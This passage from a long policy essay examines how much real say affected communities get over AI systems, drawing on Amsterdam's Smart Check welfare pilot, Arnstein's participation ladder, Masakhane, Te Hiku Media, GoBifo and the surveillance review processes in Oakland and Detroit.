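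Caseworkers could not have met the city's condition either. When the city tested its old process, it found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same direction of bias as in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that dropping the model meant choosing to return to that process. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. But the council's advice covered only the algorithm, and dropping it left caseworkers to screen applicants.

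The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. By March 2025, Bodaar was saying the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

Some of what van der Vliet and other advocates wanted appeared in later plans. In a letter from around mid-2024, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink promised simpler rules and said the city wanted to treat a welfare application as a request for help. He also planned a pilot to look for bias in enforcement, in which staff would do random checks as well as those prompted by suspicion. Unlike Smart Check's training data, random checks could show how common mistakes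 are in each group regardless of whom caseworkers suspect. They would also mean checking people who aren't under suspicion, so recipients would have good reason to want a say in how many checks the city does.

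## Does taking part give communities power?

People can attend many meetings about a project and still have no way to stop it, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found. The best-known account of the gap between being heard and having power is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which drew on American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of these programmes, Model Cities, which paid for plans to rebuild run-down districts.

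Sherry Arnstein defined participation as a transfer of power to people excluded from politics and the economy. Much of what officials called participation transferred no power, so she ranked the kinds of participation on an eight-rung ladder.

| Rung | What residents get | An example from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A seat on a committee meant to win their support | Residents sign for a new service centre, unaware that it will only refer them to the same old agencies |
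| 2. Therapy | A cure for their supposed failings | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and the local agency offers him childcare classes |
| 3. Informing | Facts, but no way to negotiate | An official gives a technical defence of putting four playgrounds in a white district and two in a black one |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give their opinions | Surveys ask mothers what they want without telling them the options |
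| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while officials decide | Residents sit on planning committees whose advice the city can reject |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia's residents can hold up a plan until the city negotiates |
| 7. Delegated power | The main say over a plan or programme | Residents in New Haven hold most of the seats on a planning board |
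| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | A Harlem council manages a metal foundry |

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. She called the bottom two nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Most Model Cities programmes were on the fifth rung or below.

People on the lower rungs sometimes get what they want. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed shopping lessons because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that these shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do. The two sides agreed to drop the lessons and set up places to borrow money. This was only consultation, but it worked because the planners chose to listen, and nothing would have made them change the plan if they hadn't.

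In New Haven, officials held a public meeting on a grant proposal they had already written. They asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic, and described the large turnout as an example of participation. Residents had seen this before and demanded control. They later formed a corporation to prepare the whole plan. The corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that would review its work.

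The ladder measures power, so a programme near the top can still be bad. Arnstein listed objections to community control: it might cost more, break up public services, reward opportunists within the community, or give residents control without enough money to use it. She also admitted that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc. A government study found that the residents involved in most Model Cities programmes came largely from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was weak evidence of what unemployed or very poor people wanted.

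### Work without a say

AI depends on a kind of participation that the ladder doesn't cover. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that a great many people already take part in machine learning. They label pictures, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or carry phones that report how fast traffic is moving. For ImageNet, a dataset of roughly 14 million pictures that helped launch modern image recognition, more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the images, according to Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*

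Sloane and colleagues call this participation as work and object that much of it happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. They distinguish it from participation as consultation, in which designers ask for people's views during a short project, and from participation as justice, which requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

"Participation-washing" is when an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look democratic, although those people had little influence or the important decisions came first. The danger grows when participation becomes a formality. For example, if a city requires developers to hold a workshop before it grants a building permit, they can ignore what people say there and still get the permit.

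Unpaid work and participation-washing need different remedies. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay people. That would be fairer, but a well-paid worker who labels faces for a border surveillance system still has no say in whether anyone should build it. Many people who help improve a dataset have no such say either. Birhane and colleagues describe the Data Card Playbook, a kit that gives people set tasks in documenting a dataset. The documentation may well improve, but the participants have little room to ask what the data are for.

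It is also doubtful whether a driver whose phone reports traffic is participating at all. Birhane and colleagues argue that people can participate only if they know they are doing so. This seems right, and it makes the complaint clearer, because the company has taken something from the driver without asking.

Even honest consultation becomes less useful as a product spreads. A company might spend months consulting tenants in one city and then sell its housing software in fifty others, where it has consulted nobody. Sloane and colleagues note that companies expect to expand at little extra cost, while each new place needs its own consultation and budget.

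### How much say people get in AI projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied how much influence participants had in practice. They analysed 80 research papers that described participatory work on an AI system and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them.

| What happened in the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
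| The team wanted participants to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its features, its objective or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |
| The project's leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The team worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |

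In a benefits office, this would typically mean that claimants could improve the letter that tells people about an investigation, but couldn't change the threshold that triggers one. Improving the letter is still worthwhile, because people can lose their benefits over a confusing letter. But a team that consulted claimants only about the letter shouldn't say that claimants helped design the system.

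The choice of sample may partly explain the zero. Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project whose participants rejected AI at the first meeting. This explains the other low figures less well, because a project can build an AI system and still let people help choose its purpose.

In the interviews, researchers said they had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money. Academics had to publish quickly and find funding for students, while company staff had to meet management's targets. One interviewee thought full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision with the team, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, and Arnstein's examples support them. New Haven's residents took charge of a plan by hiring planners and holding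 a majority on the board, so they did not need to make every decision themselves.

Companies seem to have done even less. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with nine people from commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The companies' efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide anything. When staff consulted people outside the company, they usually consulted subject experts. Many interviewees could name participatory methods they had heard of but few they had used. Most had agreed to talk because they already knew about participation, so their colleagues had probably used it even less.

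Nobody in these companies was clearly responsible for participation, and staff got little recognition for it. One person recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies also had little reason to publish this work, since doing so might reveal commercial secrets or attract criticism. Some successes, as well as failures, may therefore have gone unreported.

Groves and colleagues used Arnstein's three levels to sort the methods that interviewees mentioned, counting citizens' juries as citizen power and co-design as tokenism. But the name of a method doesn't determine how much power it gives. A co-design group that can veto a launch has more power than a citizens' jury whose verdict the company can reject.

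### Has anything changed since 2023?

A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop*, looks far more encouraging. Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects worldwide and classified 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultations. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects (65%), whereas only 10% of the projects in Delgado and colleagues' sample aimed to let participants shape the system's scope and purpose.

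These figures can't show that practice has improved, because the two surveys used different rules for what to include. Delgado and colleagues accepted papers that reported using participatory methods, then measured how much influence people had. Mushkani accepted a project only if public documents described a way for people to influence decisions, which excluded most of the weak cases. He warns that his collection is not an estimate of how common such projects are. The periods also overlap, since many of his projects began before 2023. To detect a change, researchers would have to apply the 2023 method to a new set of papers.

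In both surveys, participants rarely helped build the model, even in projects chosen because people had some influence. Mushkani recorded participation in model training in 16 projects (12%) and in model development in nine (7%). Some communities may not want to spend their free time on this. But a model's label and threshold can determine who gets help, as the American health-care algorithm showed, so people who help define the problem and then leave can lose much of the influence they gained.

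Research that aims for justice also has a mixed record. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 articles on participatory AI and social justice, published between January 2019 and July 2025. Only four reported an equal partnership between researchers and communities. Ten of the 26, including the paper by Sloane and colleagues, were mainly about theory or methods, so a fairer figure may be four out of 16.

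In some of the strongest projects, researchers already belonged to the group they were studying. A researcher on a project about "smart" streetlights in San Diego sat on the steering committee of a local coalition. A project about technology that manages service workers drew on one researcher's two years as a barista. Lupetti and colleagues think such ties help build trust, but the ties may also make it harder for a researcher to report that the coalition was wrong.

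### Masakhane and Te Hiku Media

Some communities have started their own projects instead of waiting for an invitation. Masakhane, a network of people working on language technology for African languages, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference. Companies and universities had largely neglected these languages, and there was little translated text for computers to learn from.

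According to *Masakhane* (2020), the network wanted to build a community of African researchers, create data and tools, and develop methods that research groups elsewhere could copy. The paper lists its authors in random order and puts the mathematical symbol for "for all" first to represent the whole community.

Anyone could join, without qualifications or a fixed role. Someone might begin by contributing sentences in their own language and later evaluate translations or train a model. Members published their meeting agendas and voted on them. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) describes the translation work, and its contributors included people from South Africa's parliament, a Nigerian college of dental technology and Google Research.

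Birhane and colleagues report that more than 400 people from over 20 countries had taken part by 2022. The translation project had produced 46 benchmarks, or reference results that later systems can try to beat. These covered translation from English into 39 African languages, and from three languages into English. The number of benchmarks doesn't show how good the translations were, but the benchmarks gave developers who speak those languages a starting point. The network has since grown beyond a single project. In March 2026, five of the 131 entries in Mushkani's collection used Masakhane's website as their main source.

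Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, was more protective of its data. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Companies wanted the recordings, and Western researchers generally believed that data should be open to all.

The community refused to share them. Birhane and colleagues summarise its argument that if outsiders with no connection to the language build the tools, they will shape its future. The community therefore adopted rules requiring that Māori people build any technology that uses the data and be the first to benefit from it. In 2025, Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones published the article "Kaitiaki: Closing the Door on Open Indigenous Data" (cited by Mushkani), so the organisation does not seem to have changed its position.

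In both projects, speakers of a language decided what to make and did most of the work, which puts them near the top of Arnstein's ladder. A language community can withhold knowledge that developers need, an advantage that benefit claimants lack. A welfare office already has its claimants' records, and people who refuse to fill in the form don't get paid.

### When others take over the results

Even when a community runs a project well, someone else can get most of the benefit. Birhane and colleagues call this danger co-optation. They give the example of British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs and traditional rules. Africans appeared to take part in their own government, but the arrangement mainly helped Britain enforce its orders.

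They fear that something similar could happen to Masakhane. A large company could combine the network's open data with its own data and computing power, build a better translator and keep the profits. It might also become the main authority on African languages, leaving the people who did the early work with less influence than before. (Six of the seven researchers who gave this warning worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind.)

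They warn that this could happen but don't document a case of it. Commercial use wouldn't always be a loss. Masakhane wanted others to use its work, and a farmer who can read a weather warning in her own language benefits from the translation no matter who sells it. The stronger objection is that she would depend on a company that can raise the price or drop her language, and that the volunteers would have no say in either decision.

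Te Hiku's approach prevents this for its own recordings, but outside researchers can't easily check or improve the work, and the community has to find the skills and money to build everything itself. The approach also can't stop a company from training a model on any other recordings of the language it can get, such as old radio programmes.

A community can also license its data for some uses and refuse others. For example, Masakhane's members could let schools and small African firms use a dataset freely but require large companies to negotiate. Mushkani counts licences, consent rules and committees that control access to data among the recognised ways of participating in AI. A licence is only useful if someone can detect a breach and afford to go to court, and breaches are hard to detect when companies don't publish their training data. Some critics therefore want to change who owns the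 production of AI.

### A veto and a budget

Where people can't own the data, they need some other form of power over the outcome. Residents of Philadelphia won several. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages for a Model Cities grant, then hastily called a meeting to ask community leaders to endorse it. One leader threatened to protest unless residents had time to read the application. A couple of weeks later, they returned with a new section on participation, which the city copied into its application word for word.

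Under the new rules, the residents' organisation had five of the 11 seats on the policy committee. The other members could outvote it, but no plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled any disagreement. Arnstein calls this a veto, but it was limited because federal law gave the city council the final decision. And although a veto lets people stop a bad plan, it doesn't let them get a good one funded.

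The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month. It paid residents' leaders $7 for each meeting and employed its own organisers and planners. This money may have mattered as much as the veto. In Providence, an official defended the unequal playgrounds by citing costs per square foot, and most residents couldn't follow the explanation and gave in. Observers from a federal agency could see that fairer options existed, and a planner working for the residents could have pointed this out at the meeting.

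Claimants who face a screening algorithm are in a similar position. Unless they have a budget to hire a statistician, they have to rely on the office's own account of its system. A statistician could work out how many correct applications the model flags, or whether past investigators labelled some groups unfairly. Independent advice would also make a veto more useful, because claimants could tell a harmful plan from one that only sounds alarming.

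Officials seldom offered these powers. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so after residents angrily demanded it. Arnstein concluded that the powerless usually have to take power from those who hold it. Philadelphia's residents could do this because the city wanted a federal grant and feared that a protest would endanger it.

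People affected by commercial AI rarely have such an opportunity. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that five years of bad headlines about technology companies had not affected share prices or revenue. A boycott would do even less when the people boycotting aren't the customers, as with job applicants, who can't cancel an employer's subscription to screening software. Employers and public agencies can cancel their subscriptions, so governments can help through their purchasing decisions as well as through the laws they write.

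### A right to be heard

European law gives people a weak right to be consulted. Under Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, organisations that have to assess a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". They don't have to follow those views, and they can limit the consultation to protect commercial or public interests.

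Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms those groups might suffer, but the article doesn't require them to consult the groups. The Act's preamble says only that these organizations could involve the groups' representatives.

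The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organisation, has published a proposal for more regular participation. In *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, Lenhart (2026) calls on federal agencies to recruit people who are subject to AI decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or bail. These recruits would advise on how many errors are acceptable, which measures to use in testing, what counts as a harmful incident and how people can contest a decision.

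The model is a programme at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. During the AIDS epidemic, patients pressed for a say in how researchers designed drug trials. The FDA set up an office for this in 1988, and the first patient representative joined an FDA advisory committee in 1993. The agency now has more than 200 representatives. They receive training, and the agency covers their travel and lost wages. FDA staff told researchers that the representatives ask questions nobody else would raise, and doctors have changed their thinking after hearing from them.

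Lenhart suggests starting with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. This is a sensible choice because an agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, and a company that changes its product to win a government order may sell the improved version to private customers too. The government's standards institute would follow, and Congress could write similar programmes into future AI laws.

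AI poses some problems that medicine doesn't. Patients usually know which drug they are taking, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Agencies would therefore have trouble finding the people affected. Lenhart proposes recruiting them through job centres, libraries and community groups. A few representatives also can't speak for everyone hiring software rejects, though they can pass on what they hear from others.

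The larger weakness is that the representatives would only advise. Under the draft legislation, agencies must "develop and implement strategies to solicit the views of decision subjects", but those people get no vote or veto. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, or placation where representatives sit on a committee. It is still better than a single workshop, because the representatives would be paid and trained, and could return to the same agency with more experience.

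Patients who advise the FDA have complained that they can't tell whether their advice makes any difference. Lenhart wants any trial of the scheme to measure its effect on final decisions, though the results would help later representatives more than the first ones. An agency could do more for the first representatives by publishing a written answer to their advice before it signs a contract, and by giving them money to hire their own expert.

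## Should a community's view ever be overruled?

Community representatives who have their own expert may still ask for something officials think is wrong. If officials must always comply, they may have to carry out a decision that harms someone. Anyone who favours community control therefore has to say when, if ever, somebody else may overrule the community.

### Is wider participation worth its cost?

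Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, though he doesn't defend the right of companies to decide either. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding new forms of participation alongside them.

Himmelreich thinks supporters of participation have to justify it, because it takes time and money and can produce worse decisions. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he argues that they could do so if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into systems of cooperation, but he thinks AI does none of these things in a new way. A welfare office, for example, could cut off people's money before it had an algorithm. On this view, the office needs democratic control, but its algorithm doesn't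 need separate democratic control.

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive, and want representatives of the affected groups to take part rather than everybody. They also grant that a single AI application may create no new coercion. But medicine, finance and the courts now depend so much on AI that nobody can opt out, which they call coercion in a broader sense. This stretches the word, because it would also cover the electricity grid, which nobody can opt out of either, and hardly anyone wants a citizens' panel for each substation.

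Maas and Moreno Inglés have a better reply about effects. Himmelreich attributes the pervasive effects to the structure of society, but they answer that designers build values into a system, for instance by defining fairness, and so change what happens to particular groups. The American health-care algorithm supports their reply. Black patients' poorer access to care came from society, but changing only the label the algorithm was trained to predict nearly doubled their share of the top group.

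Maas and Moreno Inglés rely most on the idea of domination, which in political philosophy means being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. The subjects of a kind dictator may live well, but nothing guarantees that the kindness will last. Similarly, a developer who consults people voluntarily can stop consulting them, or choose which of their suggestions count. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI is a new kind of coercion. It shows that affected people need a say that the developer can't withdraw, but not that they should design the systems.

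Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant, because democracies already have parliaments and agencies to govern technology. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that laws leave many decisions open. A parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, has not decided whether companies may replace their translators with AI. Amsterdam's elected council had not decided anything about Smart Check either, because it heard of the pilot only in the month the pilot was due to start. But requiring officials to tell the council earlier would fix that, and Himmelreich wants this kind of reform.

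His objection about resources is partly about fairness. The people with most at stake often have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so a process open to everyone can favour people who are already better off. Wielinga and Buijsman accept this. They cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares expecting excluded people to fill the gaps in everybody else's knowledge with expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. They suggest paying participants and asking them to govern a system more than to design it, since design takes more work. Officials would have to find another way to learn the needs of people too ill to take part.

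Paying participants need not be a large obstacle for a public agency. If Amsterdam had paid all 15 members of its Participation Council €25 an hour for 40 hours each, it would have spent €15,000, or 3% of what Smart Check cost. Staff time would add to the cost, and a small charity would find it harder to afford. Even with pay, a single parent may still not have a free evening to take part.

Himmelreich doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. If a hiring model discriminates, a vote may leave the discrimination in place. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that gives oppressed groups real influence would probably help, but they concede that other methods might work better. They instead argue that people should be able to speak and have decision-makers take them seriously, even when the result stays the same.

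In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, separate from the food-rescue project, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued having a say, or they may have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had done well. An organization could exploit this result by offering a discussion to make people content with a decision it had already made.

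Himmelreich's objections work best against a general demand for more participation in every AI project, and are much weaker against giving claimants a say over a compulsory system that elected politicians have barely examined. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

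### Outside checks and other owners

Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to require participation, so that developers can't consult people only when it suits them. They accept that no statute could list the right groups for every system, since even two hospitals in the same country may work differently. Instead, the law would add an independent person or body, trained in involving affected people, to each design process. This outsider would suggest whom to invite and check what the developers did with the answers. The developers would have to disclose what people had told them and how they had used it, and participants could contest that account.

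This would have helped in Amsterdam, where the city and the Participation Council gave very different accounts of what the council contributed. But Maas and Moreno Inglés don't settle who would pay the outsider. If the developer does, the outsider has a reason to be lenient. They also leave open what happens after a participant successfully contests the record. Someone would need the power to make the developer change the system.

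They think regulation alone will leave too much power with the few companies that own the data and computing power, so they want researchers to explore other forms of ownership, such as platform cooperatives, which belong to their workers or users. James Muldoon, whose work they draw on, proposes local, regional, national and global ownership of digital assets, with each asset managed at the lowest level that can handle it. A drivers' cooperative that owned its dispatch software could change the rules whenever its members wanted.

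A cooperative's members are rarely the only people its software affects. Passengers of a drivers' cooperative might want different rules from the drivers. A housing cooperative's members already have homes, but its allocation software decides which applicants will get one.

### When people have learned to want too little

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The people with the fewest opportunities may therefore ask for the least.

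Amartya Sen used the idea to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live. One of his examples was a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but very few of the widows did. Sen thought the women were probably worse off, but a health service that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the men.

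Martha Nussbaum gives another example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not seem angry about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand better services. Nussbaum cites this as a reason for her fixed list of capabilities.

Overruling a community's view risks paternalism, because an official who dislikes what its members want can always say they would want something else if they had lived better lives, and they can hardly prove otherwise. Smart Check's project manager came close to doing this when he attributed the Participation Council's refusal to emotion. But the child-care benefits scandal was also good evidence of what such systems can do.

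People with power can also adapt to their circumstances. Caseworkers who have screened every application for years may find it hard to imagine an office working any other way. Officials who discount claimants' wishes because hardship has shaped those wishes should be equally suspicious of their own.

Adding an opportunity is different from taking a choice away. Suppose claimants ask only for a shorter queue, and the office also gives them a right to appeal to a person. This overrules nobody, because anyone who doesn't want to appeal can ignore the right. But if claimants reject a screening algorithm and the office installs it anyway because their fears are "adapted", they can't ignore it. Adaptive preferences are a fairly good reason to add the right to appeal, but a poor reason to impose the algorithm.

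In Nussbaum's example, too, the women changed their own minds after they learned more. An office can follow that example by showing claimants how other cities handle applications, then asking again what they want. If they still want only a shorter queue, the office should be much more reluctant to conclude that they don't know their own interests. Some opportunities leave people who decline them worse off, as when a chatbot replaces a telephone line, so the office would have to ask about those separately.

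### Tenants who want to come first

A community's clear preference may be unfair. Suppose a housing association with 60 flats to let this year asks its tenants how an algorithm should rank applicants. Most of the tenants have lived in the town for decades and want long-standing residents to come first.

There are 120 households in urgent need, for instance because their homes are unsafe. Of these, 40 are long-standing residents and 80 are newcomers. Another 100 long-standing households would like to move but could wait. The algorithm gives 10 points for urgent need and 4 for a need that can wait, then adds points for long residence, which newcomers don't get. It draws lots among households with the same score.

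| Points for long residence | Urgent long-standing households housed, out of 40 | Urgent newcomers housed, out of 80 | Long-standing households that could wait housed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 on average | 40 on average | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

With 10 points for long residence, a household that could wait scores 14 and a newcomer in an unsafe home scores 10. As a result, 20 flats go to households that could have waited, and no newcomer gets one. The tenants may not have intended this, so the association should show them the table before it treats their view as settled.

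If the tenants still want the 10 points, the association has good grounds to refuse, because they would be deciding mainly about other people's lives and the newcomers most affected had no vote. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against picturing democracy as a rooted, powerless community that knows what is good and only has to prevail over outsiders. He points out that in a free society Christians accept norms that stop them from forcing other people to go to church. Long-time residents of a town are rooted too, but that doesn't entitle them to leave a newcomer's family in an unsafe building.

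However, the tenants could have respectable reasons for their view. They may have put up with bad housing for years because the association promised them a better flat. They may also want to live near relatives they look after. Instead of dismissing them as prejudiced, the association could give points for years on the waiting list or for caring for someone nearby, both of which newcomers can earn too. If the tenants object that this doesn't help long-standing residents enough, the reasons they gave were clearly not their main ones.

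The compromise of 5 points is the harder case. Every flat goes to someone in urgent need, but all the urgent long-standing households get one, compared with only a quarter of the urgent newcomers. Length of residence can also be a proxy for ethnicity. If 60 of the 80 urgent newcomers and 10 of the 40 urgent long-standing households belong to ethnic minorities, about 25 of those 70 minority households would get a flat, or 36%, compared with 35 of the other 50, or 70%. Some people would think loyalty to existing residents justifies that gap, while others would call it discrimination.

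Letting experts or politicians decide instead of the tenants wouldn't necessarily protect the newcomers. A town council answers to voters, most of whom have lived there for years, and some newcomers may not be allowed to vote. A legal right that newcomers can enforce in court would protect them better, because it doesn't depend on their numbers.

### Who speaks for the village?

Even in a fair-minded community, a few leaders can take over a process, which development researchers call elite capture. The best evidence comes from foreign aid. In community-driven development, villages choose and manage their own projects with grants from donors. *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the World Bank spent $85 billion on such programmes over their first two decades.

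Casey, Glennerster and Edward Miguel tested one of these programmes, GoBifo, in Sierra Leone and published the first results in 2012. They followed 236 villages and chose half at random to take part from 2005. Each participating village received about $5,000, or roughly $100 per household, and six months of help from facilitators. The village set up a development committee that had to include women and young men, whom older male leaders usually left out. The committees built things like latrines, community centres and cement floors for drying crops, or paid for training and tools.

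The researchers compared the two sets of villages in 2009 and again in 2016. They measured most effects in standard deviations, which let them combine unlike outcomes such as wells and market stalls. An effect of 0.2 would move a village from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Effect of the programme | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Local infrastructure and economic activity | 0.298 | 0.204 |
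| Institutions, such as trust and inclusion in decisions | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Share of villages with a development committee | +40 percentage points | +17 percentage points |

The villages still had two-thirds of the material gains 11 years after the programme began. Changes in how they made decisions were tiny. On questions asked the same way in both surveys, the effect on institutions was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.064 in 2016, so there is no sign that villages slowly became more democratic. The overall effect on institutions seems to have doubled between the surveys, but the second survey left out many of the original questions.

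J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that many women took part in GoBifo's decisions but were no more likely to speak at community meetings after the project ended. It also reports that the programme had no effect on elite capture, which was low in these villages by the researchers' measure. The trial therefore gives little support either to the fear that leaders will always seize a participatory project or to the hope that rules about who sits on a committee will weaken them.

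A later experiment in Sierra Leone compared two remedies for the power of chiefs. Villages could compete for grants by writing proposals, which took some technical skill. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel found in *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* that publicly nudging chiefs to delegate the work to skilled villagers led to better results than leaving chiefs in control. Attempts to involve more people were largely ineffective. For AI, this suggests that paying for a statistician whom claimants choose may be more effective than doubling the number of seats at a workshop.

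These results carry over to AI only in part. Villagers can see whether a well works and may be able to mend it, but claimants need data from the office to see an algorithm's errors. The trial also compared villages that received both money and participation with villages that received neither, so we can't tell from it whether engineers with the same budget would have chosen better projects. The costs do fit Himmelreich's complaint, since the grants to the 118 participating villages came to about $590,000 and the programme's first phase cost about $2 million.

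When a developer reaches claimants through one charity, its director, like a chief, decides who comes to the meeting. The developer can't tell whether the director has chosen well. Amsterdam could have checked how far its Participation Council spoke for other recipients by asking a random sample of 400 of them whether the project should stop. The result would have been accurate to about five percentage points. If most had disagreed with the council, the city would have had a reason to continue that didn't depend on its own opinion of the council's members.

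### Rights, options and elected review

Most people who want to limit community choice would divide the decision among communities, experts and the law rather than let experts decide everything.

One proposal treats rights as a floor and lets the community choose anything above it. In the housing example, the floor might be that nobody who can wait is placed ahead of someone in urgent need. The tenants could then give long residence any number of points below six. This protects newcomers from the worst result and leaves the tenants a real choice.

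But judges and legislators would still have to decide how high the floor should be. A stricter rule, that people with equal need must have an equal chance, would rule out all points for residence and leave tenants nothing to decide about them. Both rules sound fair, but the first lets the association house only 20 urgent newcomers, while the stricter one requires it to house about 40. Courts usually get involved only after someone has lost out on a flat and got a lawyer.

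Another proposal has experts set out the options and their trade-offs, and leaves the choice to the community. In the housing table, for example, tenants can't easily work out what 5 or 10 points would do, but experts can, and they needn't have an opinion about who deserves a home. This approach would also preserve the main advantage of explicit welfare functions, which is that people can see and dispute the numbers. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a fuller version called the Odyssean Process, which combines experts' judgements, models of possible outcomes and discussion among citizens.

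The experts keep considerable influence, because they decide what goes into the table. Mushkani describes a borough that can afford to rebuild only some of its pavements and crossings, and commissions a model that scores each street for ease of access. The resulting map becomes the reference for meetings and timetables. The map depends on decisions about what to measure and whose experience to treat as typical. Residents who choose between streets on the map have accepted those decisions, perhaps without noticing. They should at least be able to add an option or a column and have the experts calculate the results.

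Experts can also be wrong about the consequences. Before the 2016 results from Sierra Leone were known, 126 people familiar with such programmes predicted them. Their average forecast for infrastructure, 0.218, was nearly right. But policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect of about 0.25 on institutions, around four times the real one. The experts as a group also expected 42% of villages to enter the grants competition, and 98% did. One expert had thought the $2,500 prize too small to be worth the effort. A community choosing from a list of options needs to know how uncertain the forecasts are, and should be able to choose again once the actual results are known.

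The third proposal is for an elected body to review what officials and communities want. This suits Himmelreich's view because it uses an existing institution that can represent taxpayers, future claimants and other people who weren't at the meeting. Oakland, California, has one of the strongest versions in the United States. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), the city council must approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission, then determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safe.

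The commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff to obtain information from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. A council can't properly weigh benefits against drawbacks if the police control what it knows, so review by elected representatives needs a budget for investigation and a penalty for officials who don't cooperate.

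Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without the council's approval. Civil rights groups campaigned against it for years. At a hearing in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. One councillor answered that crime victims wanted every possible tool to get justice, and the city renewed the contract.

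Pandey and Saxena think the council treated Petty's charge of structural injustice as just another preference to outweigh. They are right that the council didn't answer her, because the wishes of crime victims don't show that the technology is fair to Black residents. But those victims also live in Detroit, and the campaigners had no better claim to speak for them than the councillors. An elected body may sometimes have to overrule the people who come to a hearing. When it does, it should answer their reasons as well as count their opposition.

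Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances" and lets the police decide what those are. Petty expected the police to use the exception repeatedly to avoid the rule. Any law that lets officials overrule a community in an emergency has this weakness unless someone else decides what counts as an emergency and when the exception ends.

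## Who is the community when a model serves everyone?

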